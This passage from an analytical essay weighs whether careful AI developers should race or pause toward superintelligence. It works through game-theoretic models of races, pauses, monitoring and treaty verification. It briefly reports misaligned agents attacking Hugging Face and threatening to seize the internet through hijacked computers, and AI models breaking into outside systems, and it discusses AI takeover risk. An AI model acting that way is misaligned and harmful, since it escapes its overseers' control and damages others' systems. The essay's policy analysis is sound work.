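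Aschenbrenner made a similar case for the United States in 2024. He doubts that a treaty could hold, because a country that secretly restarted its programme might gain a decisive lead within months. He therefore hopes the democracies will have a long lead. With a two-year lead, they could spend six months on safety during an intelligence explosion, or move much of their compute to alignment. Once it was clear that they would win, they could offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepted safety rules.

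Aschenbrenner explains how a lead would make people safer, but he also thinks that a two-month lead would leave no margin, and that the United States would then almost certainly race through the intelligence explosion. The best Chinese models are two to eight months behind, so by his standard the United States is much closer to having no margin than to having a safe lead.

Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's good practices. When people join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company but works to some extent for others. A company a few weeks behind could probably have most of this influence, so the argument is a reason to stay near the frontier but only a weak reason to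 hurry. Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei's January essay essentially reaffirmed a commitment to race because others would go ahead regardless. At the time, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but by September he was calling for one. He still thinks a full stop is infeasible, but he evidently no longer believes that no one can control the pace.

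### When does racing lower the risk?

These invented numbers illustrate what a bet on racing depends on. Suppose a careful developer's superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careless rival's would have a 40% chance in a race, or 35% if the rival had no competitor and could take its time. The careful developer would have a 70% chance of winning the race.

If the first superintelligence ends the danger from the second, racing gives a risk of

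0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 40% = 26%,

which is better than the 35% from staying out. The careful developer would only have to win a quarter of races to break even.

If both developers finish regardless, and the two risks are independent, racing gives

1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 52%,

and the careful developer should stay out.

If q is the chance that the first arrival ends the danger, the risk from racing is 52% − 26% × q, which is below 35% only if q is above about 65%. That seems high for a short lead, since a few months probably wouldn't be enough to protect people from new diseases.

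Other changes to the example matter too:

| Case | Race | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| First arrival ends the danger | 26% | 35% |
| The same, but hurry raises the careful developer's risk to 30% | 33% | 35% |
| The same as the first case, with a second careless rival, and the careful developer wins half the races | 30% | 40% |
| Both developers arrive | 52% | 35% |
| All three developers arrive | 71% | 64% |

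Staying out is less attractive to a careful developer when it has two careless rivals instead of one, because the rivals would still race each other. This is closer to the real situation, in which several companies would carry on if Anthropic or OpenAI left. Even then, racing is worse than staying out if every developer in the race ends up building superintelligence.

With these percentages alone, every outcome short of a catastrophe counts as equally good. Aschenbrenner would object, because he also fears a Chinese superintelligence that stays under its government's control. If a world where only the careful developer has superintelligence scores 1, one where only the rival has it scores 0.5, and one where both have it scores 0.75, the comparison changes. Racing has an expected score of 0.48 × 0.75 = 0.36 if both developers succeed, and staying out has one of 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325. Racing then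 scores higher, even though it raises the chance of a catastrophe from 35% to 52%. A government might reason this way about a hostile state, but the reasoning is harder to justify when the rival is another company under the same laws.

### What a race does to a careful developer

A developer that is careful when it has plenty of time may not stay careful with a rival close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks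 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by lowering its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore accepts defeat if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses

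s = Δ/e,

or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of a disaster is 60%. The follower could win with a safety level just under 0.2, but winning would then be worth slightly less to it than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets by losing. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4, and winning would be worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get by losing.

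Both teams in this example dislike disasters equally, yet the leader still accepts a 60% chance of one. The formula contains only the lead and the enmity, so the leader's good intentions don't affect the result. This casts serious doubt on the assumption that a careful developer will behave carefully once it is ahead. It also supports Anthropic's worry that American companies would skip precautions, and governments would hesitate to regulate, if Chinese developers were level with them.

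Taken literally, the model also predicts that companies a week apart will take almost no precautions unless they hardly mind losing. Companies don't currently behave this way: OpenAI paused its training twice in 2026 while Anthropic was about level with it. The model has a single final race, while real companies release many AI systems and can lose customers or face lawsuits after an accident. It may fit the last few months before superintelligence better than the present.

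Armstrong and colleagues also looked at what happens with more teams and with different amounts of information. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum. With a maximum of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
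| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. The average gap between them is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Extra teams then make it less likely that a weak team will win by taking big risks.

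Teams in this model are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A leader that knows its rival is right behind takes more risks, and so does a team that knows it is weak. Knowing everyone's capability is sometimes more dangerous than knowing only one's own, and sometimes less. With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, for example, two teams face a 33% chance of disaster if they know only their own capability and 42% if they know everyone's. Public indexes of AI capability now give developers much of the information that raises the risk in this model. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust that could reduce their enmity.

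### Does hurrying lengthen the lead?

Whether racing gives the careful developer more time at the end, as intended, depends on how the follower responds. The earlier formula for the calendar lag, (1 − a/v)/δ, roughly shows the effect. In the invented example, the leader advances at v = 10 points a month, the follower's own research adds a = 2 points a month, and diffusion closes a share δ = 2/15 of the gap each month, so the lag is six months.

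Suppose the leader doubles its speed to 20, and a frightened rival government starts a crash programme that raises its own research to 8. The lag shrinks to

(1 − 8/20) × 7.5 = 4.5 months.

The leader has raced and lost six weeks of its lead. To gain time, it has to speed up its research by a larger factor than the follower does. That is hard against another American company, which can buy the same chips and hire from the same pool of engineers. It is easier against Chinese developers as long as export controls limit how many chips they can add. In either case, superintelligence arrives sooner, so there is less time for safety work before the lead is needed.

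A leader can also lengthen its lead by holding the follower back. Anthropic's plan for a lead of 12 to 24 months relies mainly on export controls and on stopping distillation, neither of which requires American companies to do research faster. Better security against theft would also hold the follower back.

Extending the lead may still increase enmity, which would offset some or all of the gain in safety. In the formula Δ/e, a leader that increases its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 gains no safety if enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75 at the same time. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls but doubts that aggressively adversarial rhetoric about China will lead to good outcomes. The formula supports that distinction because rhetoric can raise enmity without extending the lead, although nobody knows how much of the enmity comes from the rhetoric and how much from the controls.

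### The Manhattan Trap

People who want the United States to race China to superintelligence assume that it will give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

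If the Chinese government expected American superintelligence to make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have good reason to sabotage the project or launch a limited strike on it before the United States finished it. The United States could avoid this danger if China didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race. It could try to hide the project, but the project would need so much power and so many buildings and staff that China would probably notice. China might also hold back because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

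Spying creates a similar dilemma for the leader. If China can steal the research, it keeps up, and American money has paid for both projects. If it can't, it has a stronger reason to attack. The extreme security needed to stop theft might also drive away good researchers and put the whole project in one place, where it would be easier to bomb.

Even if nobody attacks, the United States still has to keep control of its AI. An AI that could defeat the armies of great powers would be just as dangerous to its makers. Katzke and Futerman add that slow progress is unlikely to produce a decisive advantage, because rivals would have time to copy the technology or intervene. Developers who race for a decisive advantage are therefore probably counting on very fast progress, which would leave the least time to develop methods of control.

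The people who did keep control would then have as much power over Americans as over anyone else, and could probably carry out a coup. A race would also have made them work hurriedly and secretly, without public input. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an American victory might destroy the liberal democracy that the racers want to protect.

They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so it should hold back if p is more than 1/9. In a prisoner's dilemma, the lone racer would get more than 10, and each state would race whatever it expected the other to do.

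The disagreement is about how badly a state does if it races alone. Katzke and Futerman think a non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough to make both states prefer restraint. That follows if governments care only about survival, as the paper assumes. A government that also wanted to dominate its rival, cure diseases or grow its economy quickly might accept some risk to do so.

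For restraint to make sense, it also has to change what the rival does. In another example from the paper, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own AI and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't. If it regards a Chinese victory as no better than extinction, it races. It would stop only if it believed that its restraint would lower the chance of China building superintelligence, which is why Katzke and Futerman want states to be able to check on each other.

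The danger of war matters little in a race between two American companies, but the other two dangers still apply. A racer can also answer part of the argument by denying that superintelligence would be decisive. Anthropic seems to lean this way, since it warns that calling the competition a "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. But without a finish line, the follower keeps going and builds its own superintelligence, which is the situation where racing raised the risk from 35% to 52%. If superintelligence is less decisive, rivals have less reason to attack the leader, but the leader also gains less by being first.

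### How careful is the careful developer?

Developers usually judge for themselves whether they are the careful ones, and they have a lot to gain from deciding that they are. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slower one. The company was preparing to go public and talking of a $30 trillion market. Karpf doesn't think Amodei should set the pace. OpenAI could also call itself the careful developer, and both companies will race if each believes this about itself.

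In Anthropic's defence, Amodei says it has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. But in his September essay, he writes that incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe, have happened at Anthropic too.

*Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a developer's care would make little difference and that everybody dies whoever wins the race. Today's methods don't produce AI that reliably does what its operators intend. Fixing this would normally take a lot of trial and error, but people may not survive the first serious error with a superintelligence. The Chernobyl disaster happened even though physicists understood the reactor well and its operators had manuals for running it safely. AI engineers have no such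 manual.

If this is right, the risks in the break-even example might be 95% for the careful developer and 99% for the careless rival, or 98% if the rival is unhurried. If the first arrival ends the danger, the overall risk is 96.2% with racing and 98% with staying out, so racing is still slightly better. But staying out would be better if it brought even a 2% chance that everyone would stop and racing brought none. With the original, much lower risks, that chance would have to be about 26%. So people who think superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal have good reason to work on stopping the race, even if they expect to fail.

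Greenblatt is much less bleak. By his estimates, a three-month lead for Anthropic might halve the risk of an AI takeover, to 20%. That is a large benefit from having a particular developer in front, although the remaining risk is still enormous. Amodei thinks the risks can be very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The complaint is fair, and it matters here because a careful developer needs better evidence than its own good intentions before it takes a risk on everyone's behalf.

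### Two models from 2026

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would pause out of self-interest. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but its AI then has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes that risk. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs both states C. The higher the technological uncertainty, σ, the less a small advantage in the race affects who wins.

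For two equally capable states, with B = 0.15/σ, a state pauses if it expects the other to pause and

C ≥ W × (1 − exp(−B))/0.3 − 1.

It pauses even if it expects the other to race when

C ≥ 0.85 × W × (exp(B) − 1)/0.3 − 1.

For the settings that Roussel and colleagues use, these formulas give:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race | Both pause if each trusts the other | Both pause regardless |
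|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

A C of 1.6 means that a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A government that took extinction seriously would presumably set C much higher, and should then pause in most of these cases, at least if it trusted its rival.

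A clear lead changes the result. With the settings in the first row and a lead of 0.2, both states race if C is below about 1.4, and both pause if C is above about 3.6. In between, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader can pause and still win about 62% of the time because racing is worth only 0.15 to the follower. A careful developer hopes for this sort of lead, but in this model it also encourages the follower to take risks that the leader has given up.

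Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see a loss of control as more damaging. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, international summits and the safety institutes that several governments have set up since November 2023. They still think competition dominates now. Two of them work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The evidence is rather weak, since a government can worry about AI and race anyway.

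The model makes a pause look better than it would be in practice. A paused state can still win, and its AI is then perfectly safe, so "pausing" in the model means building superintelligence slowly and without risk. The game also ends when the first state succeeds. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence, which would change both the danger and the states' choices.

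*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes the opposite assumption. It models three identical companies in one country. Each company's AI stays dangerous until that company finishes its own takeoff, even if another has already finished, and a catastrophe at one company ruins all three. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. A company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize.

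Let V be the amount by which a month's delay by every company would reduce the total danger. A company that delays alone removes only a third of that danger and also hurts its own chance of the prize. With N companies, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of everything at stake, and a sensitivity κ to arriving early, the company accepts the delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

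With Gan's numbers, this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3% a month. A rule that slowed all three developers together would be worth it at 0.25% a month, because each would keep the same chance of the prize.

| What the companies do | Length of takeoff | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
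| Three companies, with no prize for arriving early | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The prize has a large effect on the risk. Extra spending on safety has a smaller effect, because the companies use some of the added safety to go faster. If each company raises its safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, it also raises its capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule, the risk would be 4%. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and the race would slow to the pace of the common rule, but foreign rivals could use the findings too.

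The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research and chose κ to produce that share, so the model isn't evidence that they would race that fast. No value of κ produces that share if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The model also keeps each company's research share constant, so it doesn't cover a leader that races first and slows down later.

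Because the companies in the model are identical, it also can't show what happens when a careful company lets careless ones take the lead. But it does test the belief that rivals will keep racing even if one company slows down. When one company cuts its capability research from 50% of its compute to almost nothing, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is only about a quarter of what the common rule achieves, and the company that slowed down has probably lost the prize.

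## Can the leader and the follower slow down together?

A developer that would never slow down alone may accept a slowdown that also applies to its rival. Two American companies could probably slow down together for some months, because they can watch each other fairly closely and answer to the same government. The United States and China would have to let inspectors into each other's data centres, and China has not agreed to slow down.

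### Slowing down without a contract

Two firms might hold back purely out of self-interest. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while both firms' AIs are below the threshold. Once the more capable AI is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

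A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If two level firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both only keep pace with the threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β). In the simplest case, the danger above the threshold is a constant λ per year, and firms discount future profits at a rate r. Measured in years of current profit, the two paths are worth

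racing = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

pacing = 1/(r − g(α − β)),

so pacing is worth more to both firms if λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β). With g = 0.5 and invented annual rates of 40% for α, 20% for β and 30% for r, the danger has to be above 10% a year.

| Danger above the threshold | Value of racing | Value of pacing | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 6.7 years of profit | 5 years of profit | Race |
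| 15% a year | 4 years | 5 years | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| 25% a year | 2.9 years | 5 years | Pace |

At 15%, both firms would be better off pacing, but they can still get stuck in a race. The danger depends only on the more advanced AI, so a firm that slows down while its rival races alongside it falls behind without reducing the danger. A firm that is ahead can reduce the danger by waiting, and in this example waiting is worthwhile if the danger is above (1 − g)α, or 20% a year. Above that level, racing no matter what no longer makes sense, and only pacing is left.

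Fudenberg and Koh find the same three outcomes when the danger rises with the distance above the threshold. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. But even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can, the firms may still race because each expects the other to. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, so firms that also cared about everyone else would pace more readily.

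The leader has to give up its lead, though. When the firms pace in this model, the leader goes a certain distance past the threshold and then waits for either safety or its rival to catch up, while the rival keeps racing until it draws level. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose little by doing this, since they are roughly level already. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but an American government is unlikely to wait for China to catch up. The model also assumes that the follower's progress is harmless until the follower passes the leader, which is wrong if the follower has done less safety work.

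#### Hidden progress

Slowing down together is harder if firms can hide what they have built. Suppose both firms are moving at half speed and one secretly returns to full speed. If its rival sees this immediately, it speeds up too, and the cheating firm gains almost nothing. If new capabilities stay hidden for four months, the cheating firm is two months of full-speed work ahead before its rival notices, and it can keep that lead while both race. The longer the delay, the more tempting it is to cheat. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep stronger models in-house than they release, so this problem already exists.

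Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about rivals could make a race more dangerous. In their model, each team chooses a safety level once and can't react to the others afterwards, so information only helps a team judge how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's result differs because their firms keep watching each other, and a firm that expects its rival to notice cheating has less reason to cheat. Real companies can also react, so openness about internal models seems more useful than harmful until the last few months of a race.

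### A pause that runs out of time

Two states that agree to pause have the same problem with higher stakes. Gan models a pause between a leading and a following country as a game in which each can keep its word or secretly advance. Each country values survival at 1 and full control of what follows at 4, and they share control equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

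| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Whatever its rival does, a country does better by advancing. Without monitoring, both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

Suppose that monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month. The discovery is useful only within a response window, w, before the cheat has gained a decisive position. For a cheating follower, Gan sets this window equal to the catch-up time. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and both end up with 1.0. The chance that the cheat escapes notice for the whole window is e^(−mw), so a country keeps its word if

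2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw).

This means that mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27m. Since cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, neither will pay for an m above 1.5/27 ≈ 0.056. The pause can therefore hold only if

w ≥ 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, which leaves plenty of time. But both countries keep building data centres during the pause, so although the gap between their AIs stays the same, a follower that cheats later has more compute for catching up.

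| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the pause is worth less to each country than the 1.0 it would get from racing. Monitoring could still deter cheating, but neither country would pay for the monitoring.

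This kind of deterrence is fairly weak. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating, because a country stands to lose 1.5 if caught and gain only 0.7 if not. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would require monitoring six times as intensive, which would cost about three and a half times what cooperation is worth. A country that doubted its rival's judgement might not accept the less intensive monitoring.

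### What would make the pause last?

Gan varies the assumptions to find out how long cooperation could last in a planned 36-month pause.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
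| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | It never starts |
| The countries are level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are level, and a six-month lead is decisive | It never starts |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can hold for 31.8 months, and after that a country that cheats would not have time to catch up before the planned restart. Shared safety research also helps because it makes cooperation safer. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and is willing to pay more for monitoring. This gain disappears if checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

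In this model, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so it would stay the same length if the two countries also agreed to stop adding chips. Stopping would be a much larger sacrifice, because companies use the same chips to serve their customers.

A close second developer makes it harder for the first to keep control, and also makes an agreement to slow down harder to police. In the table, a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement between two level countries is even harder to police, because whichever cheats is ahead immediately. If monitoring cost half as much, however, an agreement with the follower that has equal compute could at least begin.

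A very high risk can also undermine the agreement. If a race carried an 80% chance of catastrophe, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The rival knows this, so the leader's threat to restart doesn't deter it. In Gan's example, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the pause can then hold only until month 10.4. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, greater danger favours pacing. They assume that a cheating firm also suffers from the extra danger and can't win lasting control before its rival responds. Gan assumes that a cheat can win such control, which seems more realistic for rival states close to superintelligence.

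These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the national values and the cost of monitoring, and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a lasting defeat, but in the underlying model it is temporary. A follower that cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause would pass the frozen leader, yet the leader would still reach the end of the takeoff first, in month 39.6. The clock therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example for sabotage.

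### What people offered in 2026

By the summer, a joint slowdown had wide support inside the companies. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories, who include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked for the ability to slow down later, which is a much smaller request than an actual slowdown. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort would work only if it was international and that doing it badly could make things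 worse.

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which showed him what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the attack makes pacing more attractive to the companies because it raises the danger they see, but the faster progress makes pacing harder to sustain because safety research is now slower relative to how fast companies can race.

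His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same sort of access that employees have. The evaluators check that a company keeps its commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

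Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They directly address the problem of hidden progress, provided they can tell someone outside the company what they find.

In his second essay, Amodei outlined a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast they could use new models to build better ones, and provide a way to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Anthropic began applying parts of this to itself, with the six-week training delay and the 14-day wait. Lotz reports that the delay was meant mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted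 it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. But if the AI Futures Project is right that the delay gains only days, a rival has little reason to slow down in return.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said they agreed with Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed pacing. OpenAI's actions were mixed. It paused training twice, but because of its own incidents and models, not under any arrangement with Anthropic. On September 29, Altman said OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The same day, the company presented products designed to make AI more independent, and The New York Times reported that its executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before its models began to break into outside systems. Basu (2026) describes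 all of this in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The US government responded the same day, when President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It provides for internal controls, outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and let the companies police themselves. Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

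The accord could help with a later slowdown, because outside evaluators would be needed to check one, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. It mentions future laws only vaguely. Calls for restrictions have grown since then, and the balance of power in Washington is about to shift.

### What can rival companies agree to?

American AI companies can't simply agree to slow down, because antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. A promise by the leading companies to hold back their next models for three months would look a lot like a cartel agreement, even if their reasons were good. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

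The easiest way to avoid antitrust problems is a law that slows everyone equally, since nobody then has to make a deal with a competitor. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Without either, each company could still slow down on its own, watch the other, and speed up again if the other does, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do. American courts generally accept similar behaviour by competitors if they haven't agreed to it. But each company needs to know what the other has built in secret, and exchanging that information may also attract antitrust scrutiny. Embedded evaluators might solve this by confirming, without revealing a company's research, that it is keeping its public commitments.

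Some limits are also easier to check than others. Larsen and Dean propose capping capability research at 15% of a company's compute. An evaluator can measure compute, and companies could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research, so they would lose less money than in a full stop. But someone would have to decide what counts as capability research. A company could label a training run as safety work even if it also made the model more capable, and the label would sometimes be partly accurate.

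OpenAI also voluntarily promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

If OpenAI kept this promise, it would stop competing with a careful leader and use its chips and researchers to help with safety, so the leader would need neither a treaty nor an attack. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to success, and it has a strong interest in deciding that the rival isn't. It can reasonably say that two companies with equally capable models are equally close. The charter also doesn't cover a race against a rival that OpenAI considers careless, which is the sort of race that most needs stopping. OpenAI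 was still competing with Anthropic in November 2026. The clause might matter if one company pulled clearly ahead, although the two would then need to make sure that their partnership was legal.

Any deal between two companies has to account for a third. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down for six months, Google might overtake both, and a deal that included Google would still leave out Meta and xAI. All five signed the White House accord, so the government has already brought the necessary companies together.

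### What would the United States and China have to check?

American companies can achieve a fair amount by halting without China, but they can't halt for long. In Gan's model, a 12-month halt leaves almost the same chance of catastrophe whether the follower joins it (27%) or not (29%). China's participation matters because it allows a longer halt, and a 36-month halt by both sides lowers the chance to 2.3%. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes its takeoff. If the danger continues, most of it could remain, as it did after the 24-month joint halt, and the agreement would also have to cover safety work after the halt.

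The AI Futures Project's Plan A describes a long halt of this kind. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They keep developing AI until 2035, pause when it is about as good as the top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute and opens up its research. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited facilities.

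Counting chips is probably the easiest part of verifying a joint slowdown, because a frontier data centre is large and uses a lot of power. Checking what the chips do is harder, because an inspector has to distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary work for customers. A country might also keep undeclared chips, so an early count is important.

Violations must also be found early enough to respond. Gan cites an American assessment of how to verify the START nuclear treaty, which separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and responding in time. For AI, the time available shrinks during the pause. Suppose a treaty required inspectors to detect cheating within ten months. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need twelve months to catch up, which would leave two months to respond. A follower that began cheating a year later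 would catch up in 8.6 months, before the inspectors' deadline. Inspectors would therefore have to detect cheating faster every year, or the pause would have to end earlier.

Plan A's five-year pause is very long by this standard. If Gan's example ran for five years, by the end a cheating follower would need only about a month to catch up. For the pause to hold, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes. That may be possible, since Gan's figure is arbitrary and inspectors could improve, but the treaty would need a plan for reducing the cost from the start. The pause may also begin too late. According to the employees' statement, the leading companies believe they could already be close to automating AI research, and a treaty in 2029 might come after that.

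Inspections also carry a risk that Gan leaves out. Inspectors who can see enough to confirm a pause may also learn things that help their country steal research or plan an attack on a data centre. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare for this reason. An AI treaty would probably need inspection methods that reveal as little as possible beyond whether a country is complying.

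### China's answer so far

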